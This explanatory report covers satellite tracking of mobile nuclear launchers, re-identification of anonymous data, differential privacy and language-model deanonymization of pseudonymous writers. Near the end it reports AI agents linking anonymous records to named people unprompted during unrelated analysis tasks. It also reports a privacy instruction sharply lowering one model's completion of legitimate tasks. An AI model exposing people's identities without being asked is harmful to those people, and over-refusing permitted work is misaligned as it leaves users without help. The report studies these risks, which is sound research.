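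Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into an image. A second mode detects moving vehicles by the slight change in the frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that would cost at least $33 billion to design and build. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites.

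Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85 kg satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each and have a resolution of up to 0.25 metres. But each can image only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the satellites in the 2007 study. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that persistent radar coverage of the Earth would take hundreds or thousands of these small satellites.

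A radar satellite can miss a launcher even when it is overhead. Li calculated that three-storey buildings beside a road would hide a launcher from the radar about three-quarters of the time, and that a line of trees could hide it almost completely. The moving-vehicle mode registers only motion towards or away from the satellite, so a launcher driving across the radar's line of sight disappears for 36 to 100 seconds. If that happens at a busy junction, the operator may not know which reappearing vehicle is the launcher. A flat-sided metal cover would also weaken the launcher's radar echo. Li estimated that cutting the launcher's apparent size on radar to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

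### How often satellites pass now

In the early 1990s, a pair of French SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day, with pixels 10 metres wide. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, simulated 300 commercial satellites working as a single constellation. All were operating in September 2021 and had a resolution of 5 metres or better. In later slides, Moric puts the average interval between images of the northern hemisphere at under six hours with optical satellites and under two hours with radar.

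A launcher can drive 80 km in two hours, which leaves about 20,000 square km to search. It is also hard to identify in the images. Li estimated that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. At 5 metres per pixel, it is less than four pixels long and half a pixel wide, so it looks much like any other truck. Fewer satellites take sharper images, and they return less often. The simulation also assumes that one customer could use all 300 satellites, although competing companies and countries own them. Moric mainly applied the simulation to missile fields, which do not move. The combined constellation could photograph China's new fields every few hours, clearly enough to show construction and the loading of missiles.

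The newest satellite constellations come closer to the revisit times needed to hunt mobile launchers. Vantor has 10 satellites that can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day and deliver pictures in as little as 15 minutes, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, published in June 2026. Fifteen evenly spaced visits would be 96 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 64 km. But optical satellites can't photograph it at night, and it could drive 400 km in ten hours of darkness. HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that pass over most places about once an hour, day and night, but they locate radio transmissions, so they can find a launcher only if its crew transmits.

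Vantor is also combining satellites that take high-resolution and low-resolution images with AI analysis in one system. Defense One (2026) reports that such systems would let smaller countries target missiles as effectively as larger countries. Vantor's chief executive, Dan Smoot, also promotes this advantage. This is a seller's claim, and no public test supports it for mobile nuclear launchers.

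Government satellites may do better, but their performance is secret. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, began replacing a few large satellites with many small ones in 2024. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a forum for defence contractors, the agency expects this to shorten the time between images of the same place.

### The case that concealment is failing

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) describes their main example, a model of how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover. In the model, North Korean launchers are highly vulnerable to detection and attack. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to much larger countries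 such as Russia and China. North Korea covers about 120,000 square km, which is less than the search area for a launcher last seen six hours ago, so its launchers would reach a border or the sea in less than six hours.

Besides satellites, Press points to drones that patrol outside enemy airspace, ground sensors that pick up vibration and sound, and computers fast enough to sort through the results. Continuous observation in peacetime also reveals an enemy's habits, such as which roads the crews prefer. An operator who knows these habits can search the likely hiding places first instead of the whole circle. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) likewise expects no single technology to be enough. Cold War satellites passed overhead only now and then, but an operator today could combine drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers and reports from insiders.

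Combining independent sensors is a sound strategy, as the example of the three feeds showed, but better satellite images may then account for only part of any success. If hackers steal a launcher's schedule, an ordinary image taken at the right time may be enough to confirm the launcher's position.

### Decoys, tunnels and small surviving forces

A state can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran observe that even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads. More frequent images would help only if the operator had already identified the right lorry, for example as it left a missile base.

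Decoys instead add false launchers. Scientific American reports that Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks, and that Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on runways. A painted bomber never moves, so frequent images should eventually expose it, but a decoy that drives around is harder to rule out. Launchers can also hide in tunnels, under bridges or in city traffic. A tunnel with several exits makes tracking especially difficult, because whoever is tracking the launcher must watch every exit and may not know whether the vehicle that comes out is the one that went in.

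Jamming a radar satellite or dazzling an optical one stops the attacker from getting new images, but Moric warns that the other side could take this as preparation for a first strike. States may also save their best tricks for wartime. An attacker would then have no realistic data to test its model on, and no time to correct the model's errors during a nuclear attack.

Press expects AI to overcome some of these tricks because it excels at detecting faint patterns in noisy data. That advantage depends partly on training the model on more data, so better input alone wouldn't provide all of it. If the model stays the same, the side hiding the missiles can keep adapting to the same weaknesses.

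The attacker must also act on what it finds. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, doubted in Inside Science that anyone could combine so much data reliably and get it to the right people in time. Any delay adds to the age of the image, so an extra 45 minutes of checking and approval would move the attacker from the 15-minute row of the table to the one-hour row, which has more than six times as many warheads per launcher. The United States could offset some of the delay by sending its missiles new coordinates in flight, but it has not equipped them to receive any because it fears an enemy would interfere with the signal.

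A few surviving launchers may be enough to deter an attack. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of destroying them all, and on average one survives. The attacker must also destroy any silos, bombers and submarines at the same time, and Moric argues that the United States does not have enough weapons to do this to a major rival. On this view, even a small chance of retaliation makes an attack irrational.

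Press calls this the optimistic position. Pessimists reply that deterrence must also work on an enraged or desperate leader during a war, who may accept a small chance of losing a city. Nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when designing their own forces. China was long the exception, but Press says it too is now building a force meant to guarantee retaliation. Past crises are weak evidence that a few surviving nuclear weapons are enough. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear states but have never carried one out in a crisis, and attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, along with alliances, norms and geography.

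### When the danger begins

A risk threshold set at the point where an attacker can actually find every launcher would probably be too high. By the arithmetic above, a disarming attack on 20 launchers needs images less than half an hour old for all of them at once, in any weather, and there is no public evidence that any state can get such images. But the state that owns the launchers can't inspect its rival's secret satellites, so it has to guess how much better they are than those of commercial companies, which deliver images within 15 minutes.

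That guess can change its behaviour. China has traditionally kept warheads separate from its mobile missiles in peacetime, which makes accidents and unauthorised launches less likely. Li warned that if the United States declared, even falsely, that it could track the launchers continuously, China might start moving them with their warheads attached. American leaders who believed the claim might also take more risks in a crisis. Bracken compares this with the 1980s, when new American weapons and sensors together made a first strike seem possible and led to dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow. He also suggests that American tracking technology may help to explain a 2019 US intelligence forecast that China's nuclear forces would double in a decade. The forecast alone can't show that, since China could have had other reasons to expand.

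The danger may also begin before anyone can track a moving launcher. Launchers spend much of their time at known bases, and a state would want to send them out in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran argue that an enemy who sees the preparations may think it has one last chance to attack before the launchers leave. Watching a few known bases takes far fewer images than searching a country, and commercial satellites may already be adequate. An owner who knows the enemy might attack at that point has a reason to send the launchers out earlier. Bracken considers full dispersal an extremely dangerous step, which no country has yet taken.

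A sensible risk threshold would therefore depend on both what the satellites can detect and what the threatened state does. Signs that the state has begun attaching warheads to mobile missiles, or giving local commanders more authority to fire, would mean that the harm had started, even if the tracking worked poorly.

Satellite images have also made nuclear war less likely by correcting exaggerated fears. In the 1950s the Soviet Union convinced American observers that it had more bombers than it did by flying the same aircraft past them twice at an air show. By June 1964 American Corona satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet intercontinental missile complexes that then existed, and in 1968 US intelligence could report without qualification that the Soviets had established no new ones in the past year. The two countries later used such images to check each other's compliance with arms control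 treaties.

Counting silos doesn't require frequent images, because a silo takes months to build and then stays in place. A delay like Planet's would therefore keep commercial images mostly as useful for arms control but make them much less useful for finding mobile launchers. The delay would not reassure a state that mainly fears its rival's own satellites.

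## Naming people in anonymous records as other data accumulates

Each new fact about a person shrinks the number of people an anonymous record could describe. A hospital record with no name may still give a birth date, a sex and a postcode, and anyone who finds the same details beside a name can link that name to the record. This is called re-identification, and the outside information that makes it possible is called auxiliary data. The risk can grow as more auxiliary data becomes available, even if the record and the method of comparison stay the same.

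### Counting the people who fit

In a city of 1,000,000 people whose ages span about 80 years, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates and 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. On average, 17 residents share each combination. Adding a postcode that covers one resident in 40 cuts the average to 0.43.

Even with an average below one, some people can share the same details. For a record that belongs to someone in the city, the expected number of other residents with the same three details is about 0.43. If people are spread evenly, the chance that no other resident shares them is e^−0.43, or about 65%. Without the postcode, that chance is practically zero.

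*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex was probably unique for 87% of the US population. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle) repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and found a lower share for postcodes, 63%.

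Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. The city had five postcodes, so there were 365,000 possible combinations of postcode, birth date and sex for 54,805 voters. At the time, 44 states required the collection of hospital data, which often included the same three details. Anyone with both datasets could link them with a simple database search, without AI.

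Identifying the person behind a unique record still requires a matching entry with a name. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers who had contributed their DNA to the Personal Genome Project. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles contained all three details. Sweeney named 241 of these, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right. She could not name the others because the public records either had no usable entry or matched more than one person. More complete public records would have raised the 42% without any change to the volunteers' profiles.

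### The Netflix Prize

Publishers can make birth dates and postcodes less precise, but many records contain thousands of details that no one thinks of as identifying. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its customers' tastes. It gave contestants about 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, and replaced usernames with numbers. Netflix told customers that they probably could not reliably find even their own ratings, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

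*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that looks for a subscriber's anonymous record using a few films the subscriber is known to have rated, with approximate ratings and dates. The program scores every published record, adding to the score for each of those films in the record and adding more if the rating and date are close. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. To guard against false matches when the subscriber's record isn't among those published, the program declares a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

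Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough to single out 68% of the records. Eight ratings singled out 99%, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Without dates, six correct films out of eight singled out 84%, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. The program used the same settings throughout, so the gain from two ratings to eight came entirely from better auxiliary data.

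Adding more records to a dataset does little to protect the people in it. Suppose every wrong record agrees with the right one on at most half of its details. The chance that a wrong record agrees on all of m randomly chosen details is then at most 1 in 2^m, and among N records the expected number of false matches is at most N/2^m. Getting this number below 0.01 takes 26 details for Netflix's 480,189 records and 37 for a billion records, so a dataset about two thousand times larger requires only 11 more details. Film histories overlap much less than this example assumes, which is why eight ratings were enough.

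Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method with real auxiliary data, public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this kind of matching a linkage attack. For two users, the best-matching record was 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second best. For nearly all the others, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. One of the matched records contained ratings of political and religious films that the user had not made public, and the researchers inferred the person's politics from them.

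The result also exposed a weakness in k-anonymity, a common safeguard that makes each combination of identifying details appear in at least k records. The publisher must decide in advance which details an outsider might know. With film ratings, an outsider might know any of them, and which ones could differ from one subscriber to the next. Other unlikely details can also help identify people. Hayes (2014) notes that a few companies use the list of fonts available to people's browsers to help track them between websites.

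Publication is also permanent. Once someone links a subscriber to a Netflix record, any new account on which that person discusses the same films may be traceable. Language models can now pick out such clues from ordinary prose.

### Sharper scans and the same face matcher

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can reconstruct the patient's face from a scan. Researchers routinely delete the patient's name before sharing scans, but for years many did not remove the face.

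For *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had had an MRI in the previous three months. They photographed each volunteer from five slightly different angles and made ten photograph-like pictures from each scan. They used Microsoft's Azure face recognition service to match the photographs to the scans. It ranked the correct scan first for 70 volunteers (83%), compared with about one expected from random guessing, and in the top five for 80 (95%).

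An earlier study had matched only 27.5% of faces, using computed tomography (CT) scans and software from 2008. Both the scans and the software differed, so the increase to 83% does not show the effect of better scans alone. Better software clearly helped. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, report that an updated algorithm matched 97% of MRI scans in a 2021 follow-up.

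Comparing older and newer scanners gives a better measure of the sensor's effect. Slides by Schwarz (2023) include results for positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. With older PET scanners, the software matched 41%, 32% and 35% of participants for three tracers. With newer scanners, it matched 14 out of 14, 17 out of 20 and 18 out of 19. The groups scanned on newer machines are small, and if the software had fewer faces to choose from, that would explain part of the gain. The match rate also varied by scan type, from 98% to 0% across ten kinds of MRI scan. The fast scans that researchers use to study brain activity posed minimal risk.

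The risk from a sharper scan also depends on the attacker's matching software, and is greatest when that software is already good. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested free software on 182 people's MRI scans. The best programs matched 58 to 59%, compared with 98% for Microsoft's Azure, and two older image-matching methods matched nobody. Microsoft has since begun to restrict access to its face recognition service.

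### Scans without faces

Removing the face before sharing a scan prevents most of these matches. Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, tested two programs on scans of 207 people. Azure matched 98.1% of the unmodified scans, 11.6% of those processed with MiDeFace and 8.2% of those processed with mri_reface.

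Researchers once avoided programs that remove faces from scans, partly because they could distort brain measurements, but this now seems a smaller obstacle. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large American study, removes faces with mri_reface before it releases new scans. In one of its checks, reported in *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* (Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues, 2025), brain measurements changed by less than 0.05% on average. The effects on AI analysis still vary between methods, according to *Balancing privacy and performance*, which covers 600 MRI and CT studies. Removing faces from new releases also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

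An attacker can also make a faceless scan easier to match by adding an average face. In the 2021 follow-up, Azure matched 10% of scans after a program called pydeface had removed the face, and 38% after the researchers filled the gap with an average face. The average face contains no information about the patient, but it probably makes the image look more like the photographs the matcher was designed for, so the matcher can use whatever features remain. The car detector showed the reverse effect when it did worse on unfamiliar, sharper images.

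All these tests involved small groups. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out that they also gave the attacker the easier task, which was to find a known person's scan in a small collection. Searching the whole world for the owner of an unknown scan is much harder.

Jwa and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of a larger pool of people. They gave each simulated person 1,000 random features and added enough noise to reproduce the match rates seen with 157 people. They then increased the simulated population, using the Pittsburgh area as an example.

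| People the scan could belong to | Number | Matched, face removed | Matched, average face added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study group | 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| Black women aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Women aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Women aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Adults aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

This is reassuring for most people, but the table also shows that the same matcher succeeds more often when the attacker knows more about the patient. Knowing the patient's sex, race and a narrower age range raises the match rate from 0.6% to 8.6% for scans with an average face, and research data often include these details. Real faces may also differ from random features, for example because relatives look alike.

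Brain scans of the same person can be linked even after the face is removed. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) also removed the skull, aligned the remaining images and compared them point by point using four standard formulas that need no training. They tested this on 227 people scanned in two phases of the Alzheimer's study, most of them one to three years apart and on scanners of different strengths. Two of the formulas paired every scan correctly, even though some patients had developed dementia between scans. Trained methods have matched fewer people in some tests. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a test in which brain features linked 66 to 73% of people after face removal.

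Linking two scans of the same brain doesn't reveal whose brain it is, and it can help with tasks such as removing duplicates from a large database. In November 2026, an expert panel rated 34 types of brain data and judged only one, unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, to be identifiable. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 other types could distinguish one person from another, but that few public databases connect brains to names. The panel consisted largely of imaging researchers, who benefit from sharing data more freely, but its reasoning is sound for now. The panel also advises that such assessments may need revising as scanners, methods and reference data change. If a hospital's archive of named scans leaked, someone could use the simple formulas from Sharma and colleagues to put names to many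 research scans at once.

### How a DNA database reaches people who never joined

Anonymous DNA becomes easier to identify as databases of named people's DNA grow. Consumer DNA tests read hundreds of thousands of points in a person's genome. Relatives share long stretches of DNA inherited from a common ancestor, and closer relatives usually share more. People upload their test results to sites such as GEDmatch to find relatives. A police laboratory can do the same with DNA from a crime scene, and so can someone with the DNA of an anonymous research participant.

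In 2018 Yaniv Erlich, a geneticist at the genealogy company MyHeritage, and colleagues modelled how the chance of finding a relative rises with the size of the database. In a simplified version of their model, a person has k relatives close enough to detect, and each is in the database with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is then 1 − (1 − p)^k.

People have many more distant relatives than close ones. If every couple has 2.5 children on average, a person has 1.5 siblings, 7.5 first cousins, 37.5 second cousins and 187.5 third cousins, or 234 in all.

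| Share of the population in the database | Relatives expected in it | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 69% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 2% | 4.7 | 99% |

The last row agrees with the estimate in *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* that a database needs to cover only 2% of a population to provide a third-cousin match for nearly anyone. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* cites an estimate that 60% of searches in the public databases that already existed would find a relative. The simplified formula predicts that rate at about 0.4% coverage. The true chances are somewhat lower than in the table because a few third cousins share no detectable DNA. They also vary between groups, since the American databases contain mostly people of European descent.

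A third-cousin match alone doesn't identify the owner of the unknown DNA, because by the same arithmetic the person in the database has about 188 third cousins. About half are of the right sex, and if one in ten of those is about the right age, nine remain. Family trees, addresses and public records can narrow the list further. In the 2018 study, a search of GEDmatch matched an anonymous research participant's DNA to relatives who had uploaded theirs, and those matches led to her surname. The search program only has to compare stretches of DNA, so almost all of the added ability to identify people comes from the database.

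The same method can also prevent harm. In 2018, police investigating the Golden State Killer used it to search for the suspect's distant relatives, which led them to Joseph DeAngelo. Investigators can check such a lead by comparing the suspect's DNA with the crime-scene sample, but someone who only wants to expose a research participant may never check the identification.

People who have never taken a DNA test can't remove their cousins' DNA from a database, but the database's operators can limit who searches it. In May 2019, GEDmatch restricted police searches to users who had opted in. If such a change cut the searchable share of a population from 0.5% to 0.1%, the chance of finding a relative would fall from 69% to 21% with the same search program. Genealogy sites also differ in how much they reveal. *Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases* found GEDmatch more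 vulnerable than three competitors to people who upload carefully chosen genomes to read other users' DNA.

Control of genetic data can also pass to someone else. 23andMe, to which about 15 million customers had entrusted their data, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it that summer. In a talk summarised in *Opportunities and Challenges in Interpreting and Sharing Personal Genomes*, Erlich warned that re-identification would succeed more often as more genomes became accessible and advised researchers not to make unrealistic promises of privacy. He suggested telling participants how researchers use their data, auditing that use and letting participants withdraw from later studies.

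### Differential privacy

Anyone who calls data anonymous is predicting what data other people have or will obtain. Netflix got this prediction wrong in 2006, and the expert panel's ratings of brain scans will stay accurate only while scans with names attached are scarce. Differential privacy removes the need for this prediction by limiting how much any one person's record can affect what the data holder releases.

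The data holder adds randomness to its results, so the same data could produce slightly different answers. Let M be the randomised method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record and the other does not. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour took part in a medical study, which means odds of 1 to 9. If the study releases its results with ε = 1, the results can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.7, which would raise the attacker's estimate to at most 23%. With ε = 10, the odds could increase 22,000-fold, so the guarantee would mean very little.

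Suppose the attacker later obtains a leaked appointment list that by itself raises the probability from 10% to 50%. The leak does harm, but the study's results can still multiply the odds by at most 2.7, which now gives a probability of at most 73%. The limit also holds against better matching software, because nothing an attacker computes from the released results can loosen it.

The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If a study finds that most workers at a factory have damaged lungs, an insurer may draw conclusions about every worker there, including those who did not take part.

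### What the added noise costs

For a simple count, the standard differential privacy method adds random noise with a typical error of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 1, the error is about 1.4 people, which hardly matters in a count of 20,000 hospital patients but is nearly half of a group of three. Differential privacy therefore works well for totals over large populations but badly for rare diseases, small villages or minorities within them, where accurate figures may be most needed.

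Repeated releases weaken the protection because their values of ε add up. A data holder that publishes 100 counts about the same people and wants a total ε of 1 can allow only 0.01 for each, so the typical error of each count rises to 141. Tables with many columns and location records that a company updates every day use up the total quickly.

Differential privacy suits individual records even less. A film history or brain scan is useful to researchers because it differs from everyone else's, but strong differential privacy would require the released version to look much the same whoever it came from. Netflix could have published noisy totals instead, such as how many subscribers liked both of two films. Some recommendation methods need only those totals, but contestants could not have studied each person's ratings in order.

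Differential privacy protects one person's record, but relatives' records also reveal facts about one another. If five relatives are in a dataset released with ε = 1, their records together can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, compared with about 2.7 for one person. A genealogy search works only if its answer changes when one more cousin joins, and differential privacy would hide that change. Genealogy databases therefore have to rely on restricting who can search and what searchers can see.

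Differential privacy is nonetheless in regular use. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. For example, a software vendor may promise that re-identification is impossible, and the buyer has to judge that promise. In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help with such judgments. The buyer should at least ask for the value of ε, whether the guarantee covers all of a person's records or only one, and how much of the privacy budget earlier releases have already used.

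## Identifying pseudonymous writers with language models

People who post online under a pseudonym often reveal a little about themselves in each post, such as their job, their city or their opinion of a film. The Netflix method could match such details only after someone had arranged them in a table. A language model can read the posts directly, so ordinary prose can now serve as auxiliary data.

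*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models can link pseudonymous accounts to one another or to a named person. The results cover users who revealed different amounts of information, candidate groups of different sizes, and both older and newer matching methods.

### Accounts with known owners

To score such a test, researchers must know who owns each account, but they can't check the names of people who hide successfully. Lermen and colleagues worked around this in two ways. For some tests, they chose people who had publicly connected an account to their real name, such as users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who listed their LinkedIn page in their profile. The researchers removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the account, and the system had to match the account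 to its owner. For other tests, they split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles, by community or by date, as if the posts came from two accounts.

Language models summarised what each profile revealed, looked for similar profiles and judged whether the best match belonged to the same person. The system gave no answer when its confidence was too low. A higher confidence threshold produces fewer wrong matches but also fewer right ones, so the researchers reported recall at a fixed precision. They withheld their code and processed data to prevent misuse.

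### Users who reveal more

One test used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in 2024 in both the site's largest film community and at least one of five smaller ones. The system had to match each user's posts in the large community to that user's posts in the smaller ones.

| Films the user mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
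| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

With the same system, recall at 90% precision was about 15 times higher for users with ten or more shared films than for those with one. But nearly half of the users had only one shared film and just 2.5% had ten or more, so recall across the whole group was 8.5%.

The rows describe different users, so they do not show what would happen if one person posted more. People who discuss ten films in two places may also write longer posts, watch more obscure films or hold stronger opinions, and any of these could make them easier to recognise. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a study of ways to disguise one's writing, quotes a finding by Alsobeh and colleagues that users with distinctive styles and narrow interests face a much higher risk than others with the same number of posts.

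### A larger pool of candidates

More data can also make the task harder, because a larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the right one. When the system matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, it found 68.3% of them among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. If the share fell by about nine percentage points with each further tenfold increase, the system would find about 45% among a million candidates.

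A larger pool makes each search harder, but it does not protect people, because it is more likely to contain the right account. In these tests, the right account was always in the pool, but an attacker who had collected only 1,000 of the 89,000 accounts at random would have it about 1.1% of the time and could find at most 0.8% of the people. With all 89,000 accounts, the attacker would find 55.2%.

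Many real searches would be for people who have no second account. Lermen and colleagues report that, for Reddit histories divided by date, recall at 90% precision stayed at 9% or more even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match. Among a million people, 100 would have a match. At 9% recall, the system would find 9 of them, and 90% precision would allow only one wrong answer among the other 999,900 people. The test included 5,000 people without a match, which is far too few to measure such a low error rate.

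*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes similar tests on conversations with chatbots. Matching conversations by similarity re-identified 50 to 75% of users in a group of about 30, but at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500. The small group and the larger ones came from different collections of conversations, so group size may explain only part of the difference.

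### The same accounts with a different method

The matching method mattered much more than the size of the pool. Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method to the LinkedIn test by describing each person with 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. At 99% precision, this method found 0.1% of the accounts, or about one of the 987, while the language models found 45.1%.

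Part of that gap arises because the 332 attributes leave out much of what people wrote. The film test is a fairer comparison, since both methods started from the same lists of films, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the language models still did better, identifying 2.8% of users while the classical method identified none. But they missed nearly everyone, because most users had revealed so little.

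The 45.1% figure is also less certain than it looks. It represents 445 right answers, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones alongside them, so a few mistakes can change the result a lot. The researchers' analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% at the same precision with the same 89,000 accounts.

Some of the gain came from more computing time. A simple search for similar profiles found 4.4% of accounts at 99% precision. Adding language models that reasoned briefly about the most likely candidates raised this to 36.0%. Letting them reason for longer, with no new data or change to their weights, raised it to 45.1%.

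### Two ratings or eight

Unlike the Reddit test, a newer test on the Netflix data could show the effect of learning more about the same person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drew samples of 1,000 subscribers and gave the attacker two, four, six or eight ratings from a subscriber's history. They made these clues less accurate by changing about half of the ratings by one star and moving the dates by up to 21 days. A classical matcher and two AI agents (language models that could open files and run programs) then tried to find the right subscriber without using the web.

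| Ratings the attacker knew | Classical matcher | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Increasing the number of ratings the attacker knew from two to eight raised GPT-5's success rate by 20 percentage points and the classical matcher's by 42. The better data put subscribers at greater risk, but it shrank GPT-5's advantage over the classical matcher from 23 points to less than one.

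The choice of language model also mattered when data was scarce. With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical matcher, and its results varied widely between samples. Ko and colleagues found that Claude often failed to decide between several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 made better use of weak clues such as how close the dates were. A more tolerant setting for dates raised the classical matcher's score to 60.2%, which narrows GPT-5's lead.

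For film ratings, an attacker can make up for a weaker method by learning a few more facts. The LinkedIn test suggests that this is much harder with prose, because the classical method found almost nobody, however much they had written. A longer posting history did little to help this kind of automated matching until language models could read it.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their models rely on the same clues in the posts as a skilled human investigator, who might need hours for each target. They also tested an agent that searched the web for a person's real name, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The models' advantage over an investigator is therefore mainly lower cost and greater speed.

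### Identification without a request

Agents sometimes identify people when the user has asked for something else. In Ko and colleagues' InferLink test, an agent receives two tables of ten records each. One table is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. In one example, the user asks whether customers who review products also spend more over time, and does not mention identifying the reviewers.

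Across requests of this kind, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92%, 48% and 85%. The weights and tables were the same each time, so the difference came from the wording of the request.

The tasks partly explain the unrequested matches. Every task required information from both tables, and the obvious way to learn whether reviewers spend more is to work out which customers they are. The tables were also tiny compared with real customer records. But a company's analyst could accidentally expose someone this way.

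An instruction to protect privacy reduced the unrequested matches to 7% or less for all three models. But when the user named a customer to look for, the instruction also lowered Claude 4.5's task completion rate from 99% to 45% and GPT-5's from 87% to 82%.

A deliberate attacker would leave the instruction out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block such attacks, because each step resembles ordinary work, such as summarising a profile. They also suggest protecting the data, for example by limiting how fast outsiders can collect posts and by restricting bulk downloads. These limits would hinder an attacker using any model.

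### People who had not tried to hide

Someone who links to their CV from their Hacker News profile has little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or home town. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should be similar for real targets, but even then, precision would fall because there would be fewer correct identifications.

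Their web-searching agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and wrongly named 25, a precision of 90%. If only 10% of 338 more careful users were recognisable and the agent made the same number of mistakes, it would name 34 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 58%, and the 25 people wrongly named could suffer for something a stranger wrote.

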